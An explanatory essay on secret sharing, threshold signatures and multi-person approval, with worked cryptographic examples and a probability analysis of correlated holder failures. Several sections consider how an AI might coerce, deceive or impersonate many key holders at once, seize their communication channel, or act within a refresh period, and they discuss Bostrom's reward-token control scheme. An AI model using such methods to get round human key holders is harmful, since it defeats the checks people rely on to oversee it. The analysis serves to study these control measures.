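# Secret sharing, two-person rules and key ceremonies: can they withstand an adversary that coerces or deceives several holders at once?

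## Why split a secret among several people, and against whom?

Secret sharing, two-person rules and key ceremonies are ways to prevent any one person from using a valuable secret, or taking a dangerous action, alone. Banks apply them to vaults, armed forces to nuclear weapons, and the operators of the internet's domain name system to the key at its root. Their designers had human opponents in mind, such as thieves, spies and dishonest colleagues. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken an interest because people who hold a secret that an AI needs and cannot work out may have some power over it.

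Suppose only a company's finance director knows the password to its reserve account. A criminal can get the password by threatening the director's children or offering enough money. A fraudster can send a convincing invoice, which the director pays without revealing the password. A caller who sounds like the chief executive may simply ask for the password. A burglar can copy it from a slip of paper in the director's desk without the director noticing. If the director dies or forgets the password, nobody can reach the money.

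Giving colleagues copies of a secret protects against losing it when one holder dies or forgets it, but each copy gives an attacker one more person to threaten, bribe or rob. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, started from this trade-off. A key is most secret when it is kept in one well-guarded place, such as a computer, a safe or a human brain, but a single breakdown or sudden death then makes it inaccessible. He proposed dividing the key into pieces so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

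The number of holders required to recover a secret affects the risk of both collusion and loss. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not count the votes in its election because one of three trustees had lost his part of the decryption key, and all three parts were required. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* includes the association's explanation that this rule ensured no two trustees could collude to decide the result or read individual votes. The association restarted the election with a rule that any two of the three keys can open the result, which the German news site heise, in *WTF*, described as slightly weaker. The election can now survive the loss of one key, but two trustees could collude.

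If a bank vault needs two keys to open, the two employees who carry them are holders. A holder is a person or device that has one share of a secret, or one of the approvals an action needs. A share is one holder's piece of a split secret, and is useless without enough of the others. If the bank trusts five employees and any two of them can open the vault, the threshold is 2-of-5. In general, under a k-of-n threshold, any k of the n holders can act and fewer than k cannot.

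A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in an action, each able to notice a wrong step by the other. The definition of *two-person control* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also requires both people to know the security requirements and to watch continuously, so a colleague who waits in the corridor while the other counts the cash does not qualify. Under split knowledge, each person knows only part of a code. For example, one employee knows the first half of a vault's combination and another knows the rest.

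A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores a cryptographic key and uses it on request without revealing it. Banks use HSMs to check the PINs of payment cards. A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded event at which people create, use, move or destroy a key. The equivalent for the vault is staff following a checklist to set a new combination while an auditor watches.

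### Splitting knowledge and splitting authority

Splitting what each person knows is different from splitting what each person may do, though people often confuse the two. Giving two employees half of a vault combination each splits knowledge, so neither could open the door alone even if no guard were watching. Requiring two managers to sign any large payment splits authority. Neither manager needs to know any part of a secret code, and the payment system, or the clerk who runs it, stops a manager from acting alone.

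The payment-card industry's rule for keys that staff handle in readable form, which Securitm reproduces, has two aims: nobody may know such a key, and nobody may carry out an operation with it alone. The rule also excludes simply cutting a key in two, because if two people each hold eight digits of a sixteen-digit code, each has only 10^8 possibilities left to try, while a stranger has 10^16. NIST's *split knowledge* sets a stricter standard, which the vault combination in two halves fails: someone with fewer than k shares must learn nothing about the key except possibly its length.

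Split knowledge is particularly vulnerable to theft because a thief can copy shares one at a time, over years, without any holder noticing. Once the thief has k shares, the secret is permanently exposed. Loss is also a danger, since appointing a successor doesn't recover a share that only the dead holder knew. And in many systems the shares must be combined before use, so whoever controls the machine that combines them gets the whole key.

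Split authority leaves less to steal than a split secret, apart from the badges and passwords that identify approvers, and an organisation can replace an approver who dies. But it relies on the approvers' judgement, and two approvals based on the same forged invoice count as much as two based on a genuine one. It also relies on whatever enforces the rule. Someone who can edit the payment system's settings, or who has bribed the clerk, needs no approvals at all, whereas neither method can replace a missing share of a cryptographic key. Threats and bribes work on both approvers and holders of shares, but an approval covers a single action, and an approver who regrets it can refuse the next, while a share stays with whoever obtained it until the holders replace the whole set.

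Many real arrangements split both knowledge and authority, as in Shamir's own example. A company gives each executive a magnetic card with one share of its signature key. Given any three cards, a machine makes a temporary copy of the key, signs a cheque with it and then destroys the copy. The cards split knowledge of the key in order to split the authority to pay. A dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge a signature, but a supplier without any accomplices can get a false invoice paid by deceiving three honest executives.

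Requiring several approvals can also paralyse a group if every member has a veto, as Shamir pointed out. *NIST SP 800-53*, the US government's catalogue of security controls, tells organisations in the copy provided by G5 Cybersecurity to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals when an emergency needs an immediate response. It also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

### Five ways to win over a holder

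An attacker who cannot steal enough shares, or get around the mechanism that counts the approvals, has to obtain the holders' cooperation, whether or not they know they are giving it. Five routes cover most cases:

- Threat: the attacker promises harm to the holder or to someone else. Making a holder act in this way is coercion.
- Payment: the holder breaks the rules for money or some other reward. When holders cooperate willingly to use the secret against the rules, that is collusion.
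- Deception about what is being approved: the holder means to approve one thing and in fact approves another, such as a payment to an account number that the attacker has swapped in.
- Impersonation of someone trusted: the holder understands the request but is wrong about who is making it.
- Persuasion: the holder knows who is asking, and for what, and comes to believe that agreeing is right.

The routes differ in how much warning they give. A holder who turns down a bribe, or who gives in to a threat and later regrets it, knows that someone is after the secret and can tell the others. An attacker who needs three holders runs that risk at least three times. Holders who have been deceived have nothing to report because they saw only an ordinary request, and those who have been persuaded don't want to report what they know. A two-person rule therefore works best when one employee is corrupt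 and the other is honest, and is much weaker when both have been deceived by the same false document.

None of the five requires a human attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how an AI agent released without safeguards could copy the methods of rogue states, such as blackmail and cyber theft, and cites North Korea's theft of billions as the precedent. Theft on that scale would fund many bribes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists deception among the capabilities that could help a system escape human control, and defines it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including about the system's own objectives.

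Persuasion does not require a lie. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers an organisation that keeps the legal authority and physical access to shut down an AI system, yet finds it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. A holder in that position might know all the facts and still vote to leave the system running.

### Secrets as a hold over an AI

The idea that secrets could restrain an AI starts from the gaps in its training data. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that these data often omit context that people pick up from everyday contact and rarely state. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), which deals with AI tools for software, points out that information a tool cannot reach cannot affect its results. Both works treat the missing information as a defect. It also looks like a safeguard, because an AI that needs something only people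 know has a reason to keep those people alive and cooperative.

The first step of this argument is very strong for a random key. A 256-bit key is like a record of 256 coin tosses. Nothing written before the tosses depends on their results, so an AI that has read everything still has to guess among roughly 10^77 possibilities, however intelligent it is. This holds only while the key stays out of every file and message the AI can read.

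Private facts are a much weaker case. The name of a childhood pet has perhaps a few thousand plausible values, and relatives know it too. Unwritten knowledge can also be present in an AI's training data. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) holds that the material on which AI systems train, including email threads, meeting notes and draft versions, is full of reasoning habits and professional judgement that nobody explicitly recorded. Attempts to limit an AI's information face a related problem, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13*, because a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little.

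The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which John Danaher summarised for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), describes a scheme for controlling an AI with secret keys. Designers would first create a store of "cryptographic reward tokens", strings of numbers that mean nothing to people, and then build an AI that wants these tokens above all else. People would keep the store somewhere safe, hand out the tokens one by one for good behaviour, and destroy them if the AI tried to take them.

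Capping the AI's satisfaction is meant to make rebellion unattractive. The first token brings the AI 99% of the way to the cap, the second covers 99% of the remaining distance, and so on. Everything after the next token is worth only 1% of what the AI still has to gain, so a long plot to seize the whole store offers almost nothing. If defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating less than a 1% risk, the AI is better off cooperating.

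Bostrom doubted that this would be enough, partly because the AI might come to distrust the people in charge of the tokens, or fear that they would fall ill, lose power or make a mistake. It might then take precautions that endanger everyone. A secret in human hands gives an AI a motive to control people as well as to keep them safe. Bostrom also doubted that people could tell whether the AI's work was good for them. If they couldn't, they might reward the wrong behaviour even without any trickery over the tokens.

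A broader version of the argument does not involve keys. The essay *AI Needs Us?* argues that humans are too complex for any model to capture fully, so a superintelligent AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would preserve them as a source of information. A commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, the AI would compute digits of pi forever and use the atoms in human bodies to do it. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, objects more generally that an AI could probably get more of whatever it values in people by arranging the same matter differently. For example, an AI that valued symmetry would find people symmetrical, but could still rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical.

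A random key in someone's memory partly escapes this objection, because nothing the AI could build is more likely than a blind guess to contain the right number. But a page of coin tosses that opens nothing is just as hard to guess and is worthless, so the key is worth only as much as what it unlocks.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models how much people can gain by bargaining with an AI that benefits from their help. In the model, θ is the fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without that help. If the AI does not care about people and they can penalize it only by withholding help, it will give up at most 1 − θ of the available resources in return for their cooperation. If a secret guards something that accounts for 5% of what the AI can produce, its holders can therefore expect at most 5% of those resources. People stay better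 off than they were before AI only if 1 − θ exceeds the share of resources they need to match their earlier position, and Mohseni assumes that 1 − θ shrinks as AI grows more capable.

He also proves that an AI's dependence on its suppliers gives them no leverage when it can buy the same thing from any of several identical groups, because the groups undercut one another. His remedy is joint control, for instance by a coalition of suppliers. A threshold scheme only partly provides this. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an AI refused by one holder can try the other four, so each holder is replaceable. A 5-of-5 rule makes every holder necessary, but one forgotten password then destroys both the secret and the leverage.

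Splitting a secret works against a human attacker largely because the attacker has to find and win over one holder after another, with limited time and a growing chance that someone talks. A single AI system might run many copies of itself, talk to every holder separately within the same hour, threaten one while it impersonates another's superior, and adjust each approach based on how the others are going. Holders who try to check with one another might also be using a channel that the system controls, in which case five holders could be little safer than one.

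## How does secret sharing work, and what does it guarantee?

Secret sharing enforces a threshold by arithmetic, so no guard or clerk has to count the holders. Shamir introduced his scheme with a puzzle from a 1968 combinatorics textbook. Eleven scientists want to lock a secret project's documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open together but no five can. The puzzle is to find the smallest number of padlocks the cabinet needs and the smallest number of keys each scientist must carry.

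The cabinet needs 462 padlocks, and each scientist needs 252 keys. For every group of five scientists, there must be a padlock that none of them can open. Each of the other six needs a key to it, because any one of them would bring the group up to the threshold of six. Two different groups of five can't share a padlock, because together they contain at least six people, who must be able to open the cabinet. Eleven people can form 462 groups of five, so there are 462 padlocks. Each scientist holds a key for each of the 252 groups of five that the other ten can form. These numbers grow exponentially, and with 21 scientists and a threshold of 11, the cabinet would need 352,716 padlocks.

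### A curve instead of padlocks

Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Likewise, three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through two. In general, k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, an expression whose highest power of x is k − 1.

Shamir's threshold scheme relies on the fact that k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. The dealer, the person or machine that splits the secret, picks a random polynomial of that degree whose value at x = 0 is the secret. Holder 1 gets the polynomial's value at x = 1, holder 2 gets its value at x = 2, and so on. Any k holders can combine their points to find the polynomial and therefore the secret.

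With ordinary numbers, a few points could reveal something about the secret, such as its rough size. The scheme therefore does its arithmetic modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. Modulo 17, for example, 15 + 5 is 3. The prime has to be larger than both the secret and the number of holders.

Suppose the secret is 13, the threshold is 3-of-5 and the prime is 17. The dealer draws two random numbers, 10 and 2, and uses them as the remaining coefficients of the polynomial f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x².

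| Holder | f(x) before reduction | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 8 |
| 2 | 41 | 7 |
| 3 | 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 85 | 0 |
| 5 | 113 | 11 |

Three holders can recover the secret without working out the whole curve. Lagrange interpolation gives the curve's value at zero as a weighted sum of their shares. Each holder's weight depends only on who is taking part. Holder i's weight is the product of j/(j − i) over every other participant j. For holders 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1, so the secret is 3·8 − 3·7 + 1·10 = 13.

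Any other three holders get the same answer. For holders 2, 4 and 5, the weights modulo 17 are 9, 12 and 14, and 9·7 + 12·0 + 14·11 = 217, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. Holder 4's share is as useful as the others, even though it is 0. Some of these weights start out as fractions, so computing them requires division modulo 17. Dividing by 3 means multiplying by 6, because 3·6 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1. The modulus is prime so that every number except 0 has such a multiplier.

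Unlike the padlocks, this scheme scales well. Each share is no larger than the secret, and a sixteen-bit modulus is enough for about 64,000 shares. A company can add a sixth holder by computing f(6), which is 9, without changing the other five shares. It can also give some people more weight. In Shamir's example with a threshold of three, the president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, so the president can sign alone. Removing a holder is harder, because a departing executive's share must become inaccessible even to the executive, and the company can't check that nobody kept a copy.

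George Blakley independently published a different threshold scheme in 1979, which Shamir described as somewhat less efficient.

### Why two shares reveal nothing

Suppose an attacker has stolen the shares of holders 1 and 2, which are 8 and 7, and knows the prime and the threshold. By the weighted sum above, the secret is 3·8 − 3·7 + y, or 3 + y, where y is holder 3's unknown share. As y runs from 0 to 16, the secret takes each of the 17 possible values exactly once. For example, if y is 14, the secret is 0 and the curve is 4x + 4x². If y is 6, the secret is 9 and the curve is 9 + 16x. All 17 curves pass through both stolen points, and the dealer was equally likely to draw the coefficients of any of them.

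The proof depends on the dealer choosing the coefficients uniformly at random, with zero allowed. The curve for a secret of 9 has an x² coefficient of zero, so if the dealer excluded zero, the attacker could rule out 9.

More computing power doesn't help an attacker who has too few shares. A long encrypted message usually has only one key that turns it into sensible text, so a fast enough computer could find the key by trying them all. With two of the three shares needed, the same search would produce a list of 17 possible secrets and no way to tell which is correct. Sharing a real key would use a far larger prime, so the list would be astronomically long. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security because the stolen shares contain no information about the secret.

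An AI with k − 1 shares knows no more about the secret than it did without them. It can still guess a weak password, just as it could with no shares, and a random key remains as safe as before. The kth share reveals the whole secret. When k = 3 and there are 17 equally likely secrets, the third share leaves only one.

### Dishonest dealers and holders

This proof covers attackers who read shares, but not people who lie about them. Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 meet to recover the secret and holder 3 announces 11 instead of 10. The sum comes to 14 instead of 13, and the other two can't tell that it is wrong. Holder 3 has seen their shares and knows that the result is too high by 1, so only holder 3 learns the secret.

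A dishonest dealer can do more damage. If the dealer gives holder 5 a share of 12 instead of 11, holders 1, 2 and 3 will still recover 13, but holders 1, 2 and 5 will get 16, and holders 2, 4 and 5 will get 10. Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, pointed out that honest holders might not realise that different groups would recover different secrets. Holders of a backup key would find out only when they needed to recover it.

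Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check their share when they receive it. Earlier versions required holders to exchange messages with the dealer. In Feldman's version, the dealer publishes one set of numbers and each holder checks their share against them alone, so it would work even for a secret shared among an entire nation.

The check uses powers of a fixed number g modulo a second, larger prime. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so holders can do arithmetic on hidden numbers. In the running example, the second prime can be 103 and g can be 8, because the powers of 8 modulo 103 repeat after exactly 17 steps. The dealer raises 8 to each of the coefficients 13, 10 and 2, and publishes the results, 30, 93 and 64. Holder 3 has the share 10 and should find that 8¹⁰ equals 30 · 93³ · 64⁹ modulo 103, where the exponents 3 and 9 are the holder's number and its square. Both sides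 come to 93, so the share is good. A false share of 11 would give 23 on the left. At recovery, the others can test every announced share in the same way, which exposes the lying holder.

This gives up some secrecy. The published number 30 is 8 raised to the secret, and anyone can list the 17 powers of 8 and see that the secret is 13. Reversing the calculation is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long. But the secret is now protected only by the difficulty of that computation, which a better algorithm or a large quantum computer could remove.

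Pedersen's *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* restored the original guarantee by having the dealer mix a second set of random numbers into the published values. Each published value is then compatible with every possible secret, so fewer than k holders again learn nothing, however much computing power they have. However, each holder has to store two numbers instead of one, and a dealer who could solve the discrete logarithm problem could pass off false shares as good ones. That weakness is probably preferable to Feldman's for a secret that has to last for decades, because a dealer has to cheat while handing out the shares, whereas an attacker can save Feldman's published numbers and wait for a faster computer.

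Neither check stops the dealer from keeping a copy of the secret or selling it. Both work only if every holder sees the same published numbers. If the dealer controlled the holders' only means of communication, it could give each one a false share and a different set of numbers to match.

### Replacing shares before an attacker has enough

*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) describes an attacker who breaks into one machine after another as a virus moving through a network. This kind of attacker is now called a mobile adversary. The virus may eventually infect every machine, but only a limited fraction in any one round, because the defenders find and clean machines as fast as it spreads.

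In 1995, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, applied the idea to stored secrets. Their holders are servers, which replace all their shares at regular intervals without changing the secret or ever reassembling it. This is share refresh, and it works because adding two curves adds their values at every point. If the holders add a random curve that is zero at x = 0, every share changes and the secret stays the same. A refresh has three steps:

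1. Each holder picks a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose value at zero is 0.
2. Each holder secretly sends every other holder the value of that polynomial at the recipient's number.
3. Each holder adds up the values for its own number, adds the total to its old share, and erases everything except the result.

If the five holders' polynomials add up to x + 5x² modulo 17, the shares 8, 7, 10, 0 and 11 become 14, 12, 7, 16 and 5. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can still recover the secret, since 3·14 − 3·12 + 7 = 13. But a thief who copied the shares of holders 1 and 2 before the refresh and holder 3's share after it would get 3·8 − 3·7 + 7 = 10 instead of 13.

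If a secret has to last five years and the holders refresh their shares weekly, the attacker has one week, rather than five years, to collect k shares. Herzberg and colleagues added verification because a corrupt holder could otherwise submit a polynomial that isn't zero at x = 0 and destroy the secret. They also gave the remaining holders a way to rebuild a lost or damaged share for its owner without seeing it. An attacker who can't collect k shares might still try to destroy enough shares to make the secret unrecoverable, and regular repair limits that risk too.

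The method depends on holders erasing their old shares. Refreshing the shares doesn't change the secret, so three shares from the same week, such as a forgotten set of backups, still reveal it ten years later. If an attacker controls a server during a refresh, that server counts as corrupted in both the week before and the week after.

The protocol has to remove the attacker from a server once someone detects the intrusion. Herzberg and colleagues assumed that the system's managers could do this by rebooting the machine and installing clean software. There is no equivalent for an employee who has accepted a bribe or whose family is under threat, and who will probably hand over the new share as readily as the old one. Refreshing shares therefore protects well against past leaks but poorly against a holder whom the attacker still controls. It also does little against a fast attack, since an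 AI that approached all five holders on the same afternoon would be acting within a single refresh period even if they refreshed their shares every day.

### Keys that nobody ever holds

Even with honest holders and regular refreshes, the dealer knows the whole secret at the start. Distributed key generation removes the need for a single dealer. Pedersen showed how a group can choose a secret jointly and share it verifiably among its own members. Each member acts as the dealer of a random number, and each holder adds up the shares it receives, as in a refresh. The holders then have shares of the sum of all the random numbers, but nobody has calculated the sum itself. If three members pick 5, 12 and 13, their joint secret is 30, or 13 modulo 17, and each member knows only their own number.

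A corrupt member can still bias the key this procedure produces by waiting to see the others' published values before acting, so the key is no longer perfectly random. Later protocols prevent this with extra steps, but the bias doesn't always matter. *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk, 2007) proved that Pedersen's simpler procedure is good enough for threshold signatures based on Schnorr signatures. *SoK* (2025), a survey of later protocols, describes distributed key generation as a fundamental component of threshold cryptography.

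The key could still come together in one place during use, as it does in the machine that reads the executives' magnetic cards. A threshold signature avoids this because k holders compute the signature jointly without assembling the key. Pedersen (1992) described such a method in *Distributed Provers and Verifiable Secret Sharing Based on the Discrete Logarithm Problem*. It lets the holders use the key repeatedly without revealing their shares.

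A digital signature is a number that only the owner of a private key can produce for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Schnorr signatures are especially easy to split among several holders. The signer picks a one-time random number r, raises a fixed public number g to the power r, and publishes the result. A hash function combines this result, the public key and the message into a number c, called the challenge. The signer then computes z = r + c·s, where s is the private key. Because this takes only addition and multiplication by a known number, each holder can compute a part of z from a share of s, and the parts add up to z.

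In the running example, the private key is 13 and the public key is 8¹³, or 30 modulo 103. Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 pick the one-time numbers 4, 9 and 6, and the challenge is 5. Each holder multiplies the challenge by its Lagrange weight and its share, and adds its one-time number. Modulo 17, the results are 5, 6 and 5, which sum to 16. Anyone can check the signature by comparing 8¹⁶ with 64 · 30⁵, where 64 is the product of the three published one-time values. Both equal 13 modulo 103, so the signature is valid. The private key is also 13, but this is a coincidence. Nobody has combined the shares 8, 7 and 10, and the one-time numbers prevent anyone from calculating the shares from the results.

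The best-known scheme of this kind is FROST. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it as RFC 9591, part of a numbered series of technical documents about the internet. In the first round, each signer generates two one-time numbers and sends their public versions to a coordinator. In the second, the coordinator sends out the message and the list of public versions, and each signer returns a part of the signature. Each signer multiplies the second one-time number by a factor tied to that message and list, which blocks a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes. Signers must never use a one-time number twice, because two answers made with the same number would expose that signer's share.

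FROST can produce signatures that existing software accepts as ordinary ones, so the recipient doesn't need to know that several people signed. The protocol doesn't guarantee a signature, since any one of the chosen signers can block it by refusing or by sending an invalid part. The coordinator can identify whoever sent an invalid part and try again with someone else. RFC 9591, which specifies FROST, doesn't prescribe a method of key generation, and if an organisation uses a dealer, one machine again holds the whole key for a time.

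Threshold signatures limit what an attacker gains by deception. Under the magnetic-card scheme, three deceived executives could put the whole key into a rigged machine, and the attacker could then sign anything. With FROST, three deceived signers produce one false signature, and the attacker has to deceive them again to get another. However, the coordinator chooses the message, and Connolly and colleagues leave it to each application to check whether the signers ought to approve it. FROST also gives no protection if three holders hand over their shares, because whoever collects them can reconstruct the key.

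### NIST's threshold call

No general US government standard for threshold cryptography exists yet. RFC 9591 is informational, and its text describes it as "not a standard". In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited teams of cryptographers to submit schemes for public analysis. The aim is to collect reference material that NIST can use for later recommendations, so the process won't directly produce a standard either.

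Teams first had to present a preview of their plans. NIST lists 60 previews in three rounds, the last of which ended on 13 October 2026. They include FROST and several threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. The original timetable asked for complete packages, with specifications, working code and test results, by 19 October, but NIST postponed confirming the deadlines until after the third round. Systems meant to last need quantum resistance because NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, whose security depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve.

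The call distinguishes three abilities an attacker may have. An active attacker makes corrupted holders break the rules of the protocol. An adaptive attacker chooses whom to corrupt during the protocol, based on what it has seen so far. A mobile attacker keeps corrupting more holders over many runs, even as the defenders win some back. Brandão and Peralta require a proof of security against active attackers. They strongly prefer a proof for adaptive attackers too, but because such proofs are difficult, they relaxed the requirement to a reasoned technical argument. For mobile attackers, they require only a discussion of how to recover. An AI that adjusted its approach to each holder based on how the others had responded would be adaptive, so a scheme could meet the minimum requirements without a proof that it is secure against such an AI.

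### Fewer than k corrupted holders

All these guarantees hold only if the number of corrupted holders stays below a limit. For threshold schemes in general, Connolly and colleagues state that the adversary can corrupt "strictly fewer than a threshold number" of the signers. With share refresh, the limit applies to each period separately, so the guarantees hold even if an attacker corrupts every holder over the years, as long as it never corrupts k of them in the same period. Herzberg and colleagues also require that fewer than half of the holders be corrupt in any period, because the honest holders must be able to repair the damage.

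Within that limit, the theorems assume a powerful attacker. Feldman assumed that a single adversary might coordinate all the faulty participants, which he called the hardest case to guard against. Herzberg and colleagues let the attacker read a corrupted server's secrets, alter its data, change its behaviour, disconnect it, or do any combination of these. The proofs therefore already cover an AI that perfectly directs two corrupted holders out of five.

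Herzberg and colleagues' proof assumes that the adversary can hear everything on the common channel and add its own messages, but can't alter an honest server's messages or stop them from arriving. An AI that ran the network between the holders could alter or block those messages, so the proof wouldn't apply even if every holder was honest.

The mathematics doesn't cover how an attacker corrupts a holder or how likely the attempt is to succeed. A stolen laptop, a bribe and a threat to someone's child each count as one corrupted holder. The designers choose k, and the claim that an attacker will corrupt fewer than k holders is a judgement about people, devices and the links between them. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, an attacker with two shares learns nothing about the secret from them, but it may know how to get a third, especially if the method that worked on the first two holders also works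 on the others.

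## How much safer are several holders when attacks are not independent?

A simple probability model shows how much protection a threshold adds when attacks on the holders are independent, meaning that success with one holder makes success with another neither more nor less likely. If an attacker wins over each of n holders with probability p, the chance of winning over at least k of them is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

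C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly j holders give in.

Under a 3-of-5 threshold, if each holder independently has a 10% chance (p) of giving in, the chance that exactly three do is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. The chance that four or five do adds about 0.05%, for a total of about 0.86%. This is nearly twelve times lower than the 10% risk with a single holder. The 10% and the other probabilities in these examples are only illustrations. Real rates depend on who the holders are and who is attacking them.

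### When one cause reaches every holder

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that makes several holders fail together. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of an event that gives the attacker all five shares, such as a flaw in software that all five holders use. The attacker's overall chance of success is now 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 2.8%. The shared cause accounts for about 70% of that.

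Adding more holders barely lowers the total risk. Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 cuts the independent part almost tenfold, from 0.86% to 0.09%, but the total falls only from 2.8% to 2.1%. It can't fall below the 2% shared risk, however many holders are added. Keeping five holders and halving the shared risk to 1% lowers the total further, to about 1.8%.

Holders' failures can also be correlated without any single event that compromises all of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an attacker's forged letter is good enough to fool half of all people, and otherwise it fools no one. Any one holder still has a 10% chance of falling for it. But a good forgery has a 50% chance of fooling at least three holders out of five, so the attacker's overall chance is 20% of 50%, or 10%. The 3-of-5 threshold gives no more protection than a single holder would. An organisation that knew only how often each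 employee falls for forgeries couldn't tell this case from one where holders fail independently.

NIST (2019) presents threshold schemes as a way to mitigate single points of failure in technology and people, but in practice the holders often share a new one. In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira found that the trustees who hold decryption keys in electronic elections typically all use identical software, often on devices that the election's organisers supply. If that software leaked keys, it would leak every trustee's key, however honest the trustees were. Even with sound software, the trustees probably wouldn't notice if a curious administrator asked them for a few extra decryptions.

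A 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, used a threshold scheme with ordinary citizens as trustees. Each trustee had a device that required their fingerprint, but the election administrator kept the devices in safes with thumb drives that held copies of the keys. An attacker who could open the safes might have been able to use the keys without involving any trustee.

Swiss Post holds four of the keys for Swiss government elections on four machines with different operating systems, so that a flaw in Windows would expose only one of them. The other three systems are all versions of Linux, though, and may share flaws. Benaloh and colleagues also note that the teams running the machines all seem to work under Swiss Post's authority, so an order from its management might expose all four keys. The cantons that organise the elections generate further keys, which probably adds more independence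 than a fifth operating system would.

Some causes of joint failure lie outside the holders' machines. Using different operating systems doesn't help if all the keys rely on the same weak mathematics. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that AI companies privately disclosed discoveries affecting some deployed cryptography, which makes this worry less remote. Holders with separate keys can also be deceived together if they all read the request through the same tampered web interface, as the signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit did in 2025.

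### Repeated attempts

The 0.86% figure is for an attacker who tries each holder once. If each holder faces ten independent attempts, a given holder has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of resisting all ten. The attacker wins over a given holder about 65% of the time, and at least three of the five about 77% of the time.

The threshold becomes a disadvantage once each holder is more likely than not to give in, which takes seven attempts in this example. An attacker is then more likely to win over three of the five holders than to win over one particular person.

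Real attempts on the same person are rarely independent. Someone who turned down a bribe yesterday will probably turn down the same bribe today, so ten attempts may achieve less than they do in the model, though an attacker who learns from each refusal may achieve more. More attempts also give holders more chances to raise the alarm. If there is a 10% chance that a holder reports each attempt, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has only about a 0.5% chance of going unreported. Reporting helps only if the holders recognise the attempts as attacks and a report arrives before the attacker has three shares. An AI that made all 50 attempts within an hour could finish before anyone acted on a warning.

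Refreshing shares makes persistence much less useful to an attacker who steals them from honest holders. With a refresh after every round, the attacker has to get three shares in a single round. The chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds is about 8%, compared with 77% without refreshes. Benaloh and colleagues recommend regular refreshes for this reason in their design for elections, where protected areas of computer chips hold the shares. Where holders give approvals instead of shares, an expiry time has a similar effect. If requests lapse every evening, an attacker can't collect approvals for one over several weeks.

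A refresh doesn't help against holders whom the attacker still controls, so the 77% still applies in that case. It also doesn't prevent a common-cause failure. If every round also carries a 2% chance of an event that exposes all five current shares, the attacker's chance over ten rounds is about 25%, even with a refresh after every round.

### Lost shares

Raising the threshold makes a secret harder to steal but easier to lose. If any k of n shares can recover the secret, losing n − k + 1 of them makes it unrecoverable. Suppose each share independently has a 5% chance of being lost. Under a 3-of-3 rule, losing any share loses the secret, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. Under a 2-of-3 rule, at least two shares must be lost, which has a chance of about 0.7%.

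The next table compares several arrangements, assuming an attacker has a 10% chance of getting any given share, its holder has a 5% chance of losing it, and all these risks are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of loss | Holders needed to block an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 5% | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 14.3% | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 22.6% | 1 |
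| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.12% | 3 |
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 0.003% | 4 |

With three holders, a higher threshold makes the secret harder to steal but easier to lose. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 lowers both risks but requires finding and equipping two more people. The improvement is smaller if several shares can be lost together, for example in a fire at the building where everyone keeps them.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used a 3-of-3 rule in its 2025 election, so all three trustees had to take part in decrypting the result. Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to Turner, in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Two trustees then uploaded their parts of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his key, so the result could not be decrypted. Yung was one of the two cryptographers who had described the mobile adversary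 in 1991. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Yung resigned as a trustee, Michel Abdalla replaced him, and members voted again on the same candidates between 21 November and 20 December.

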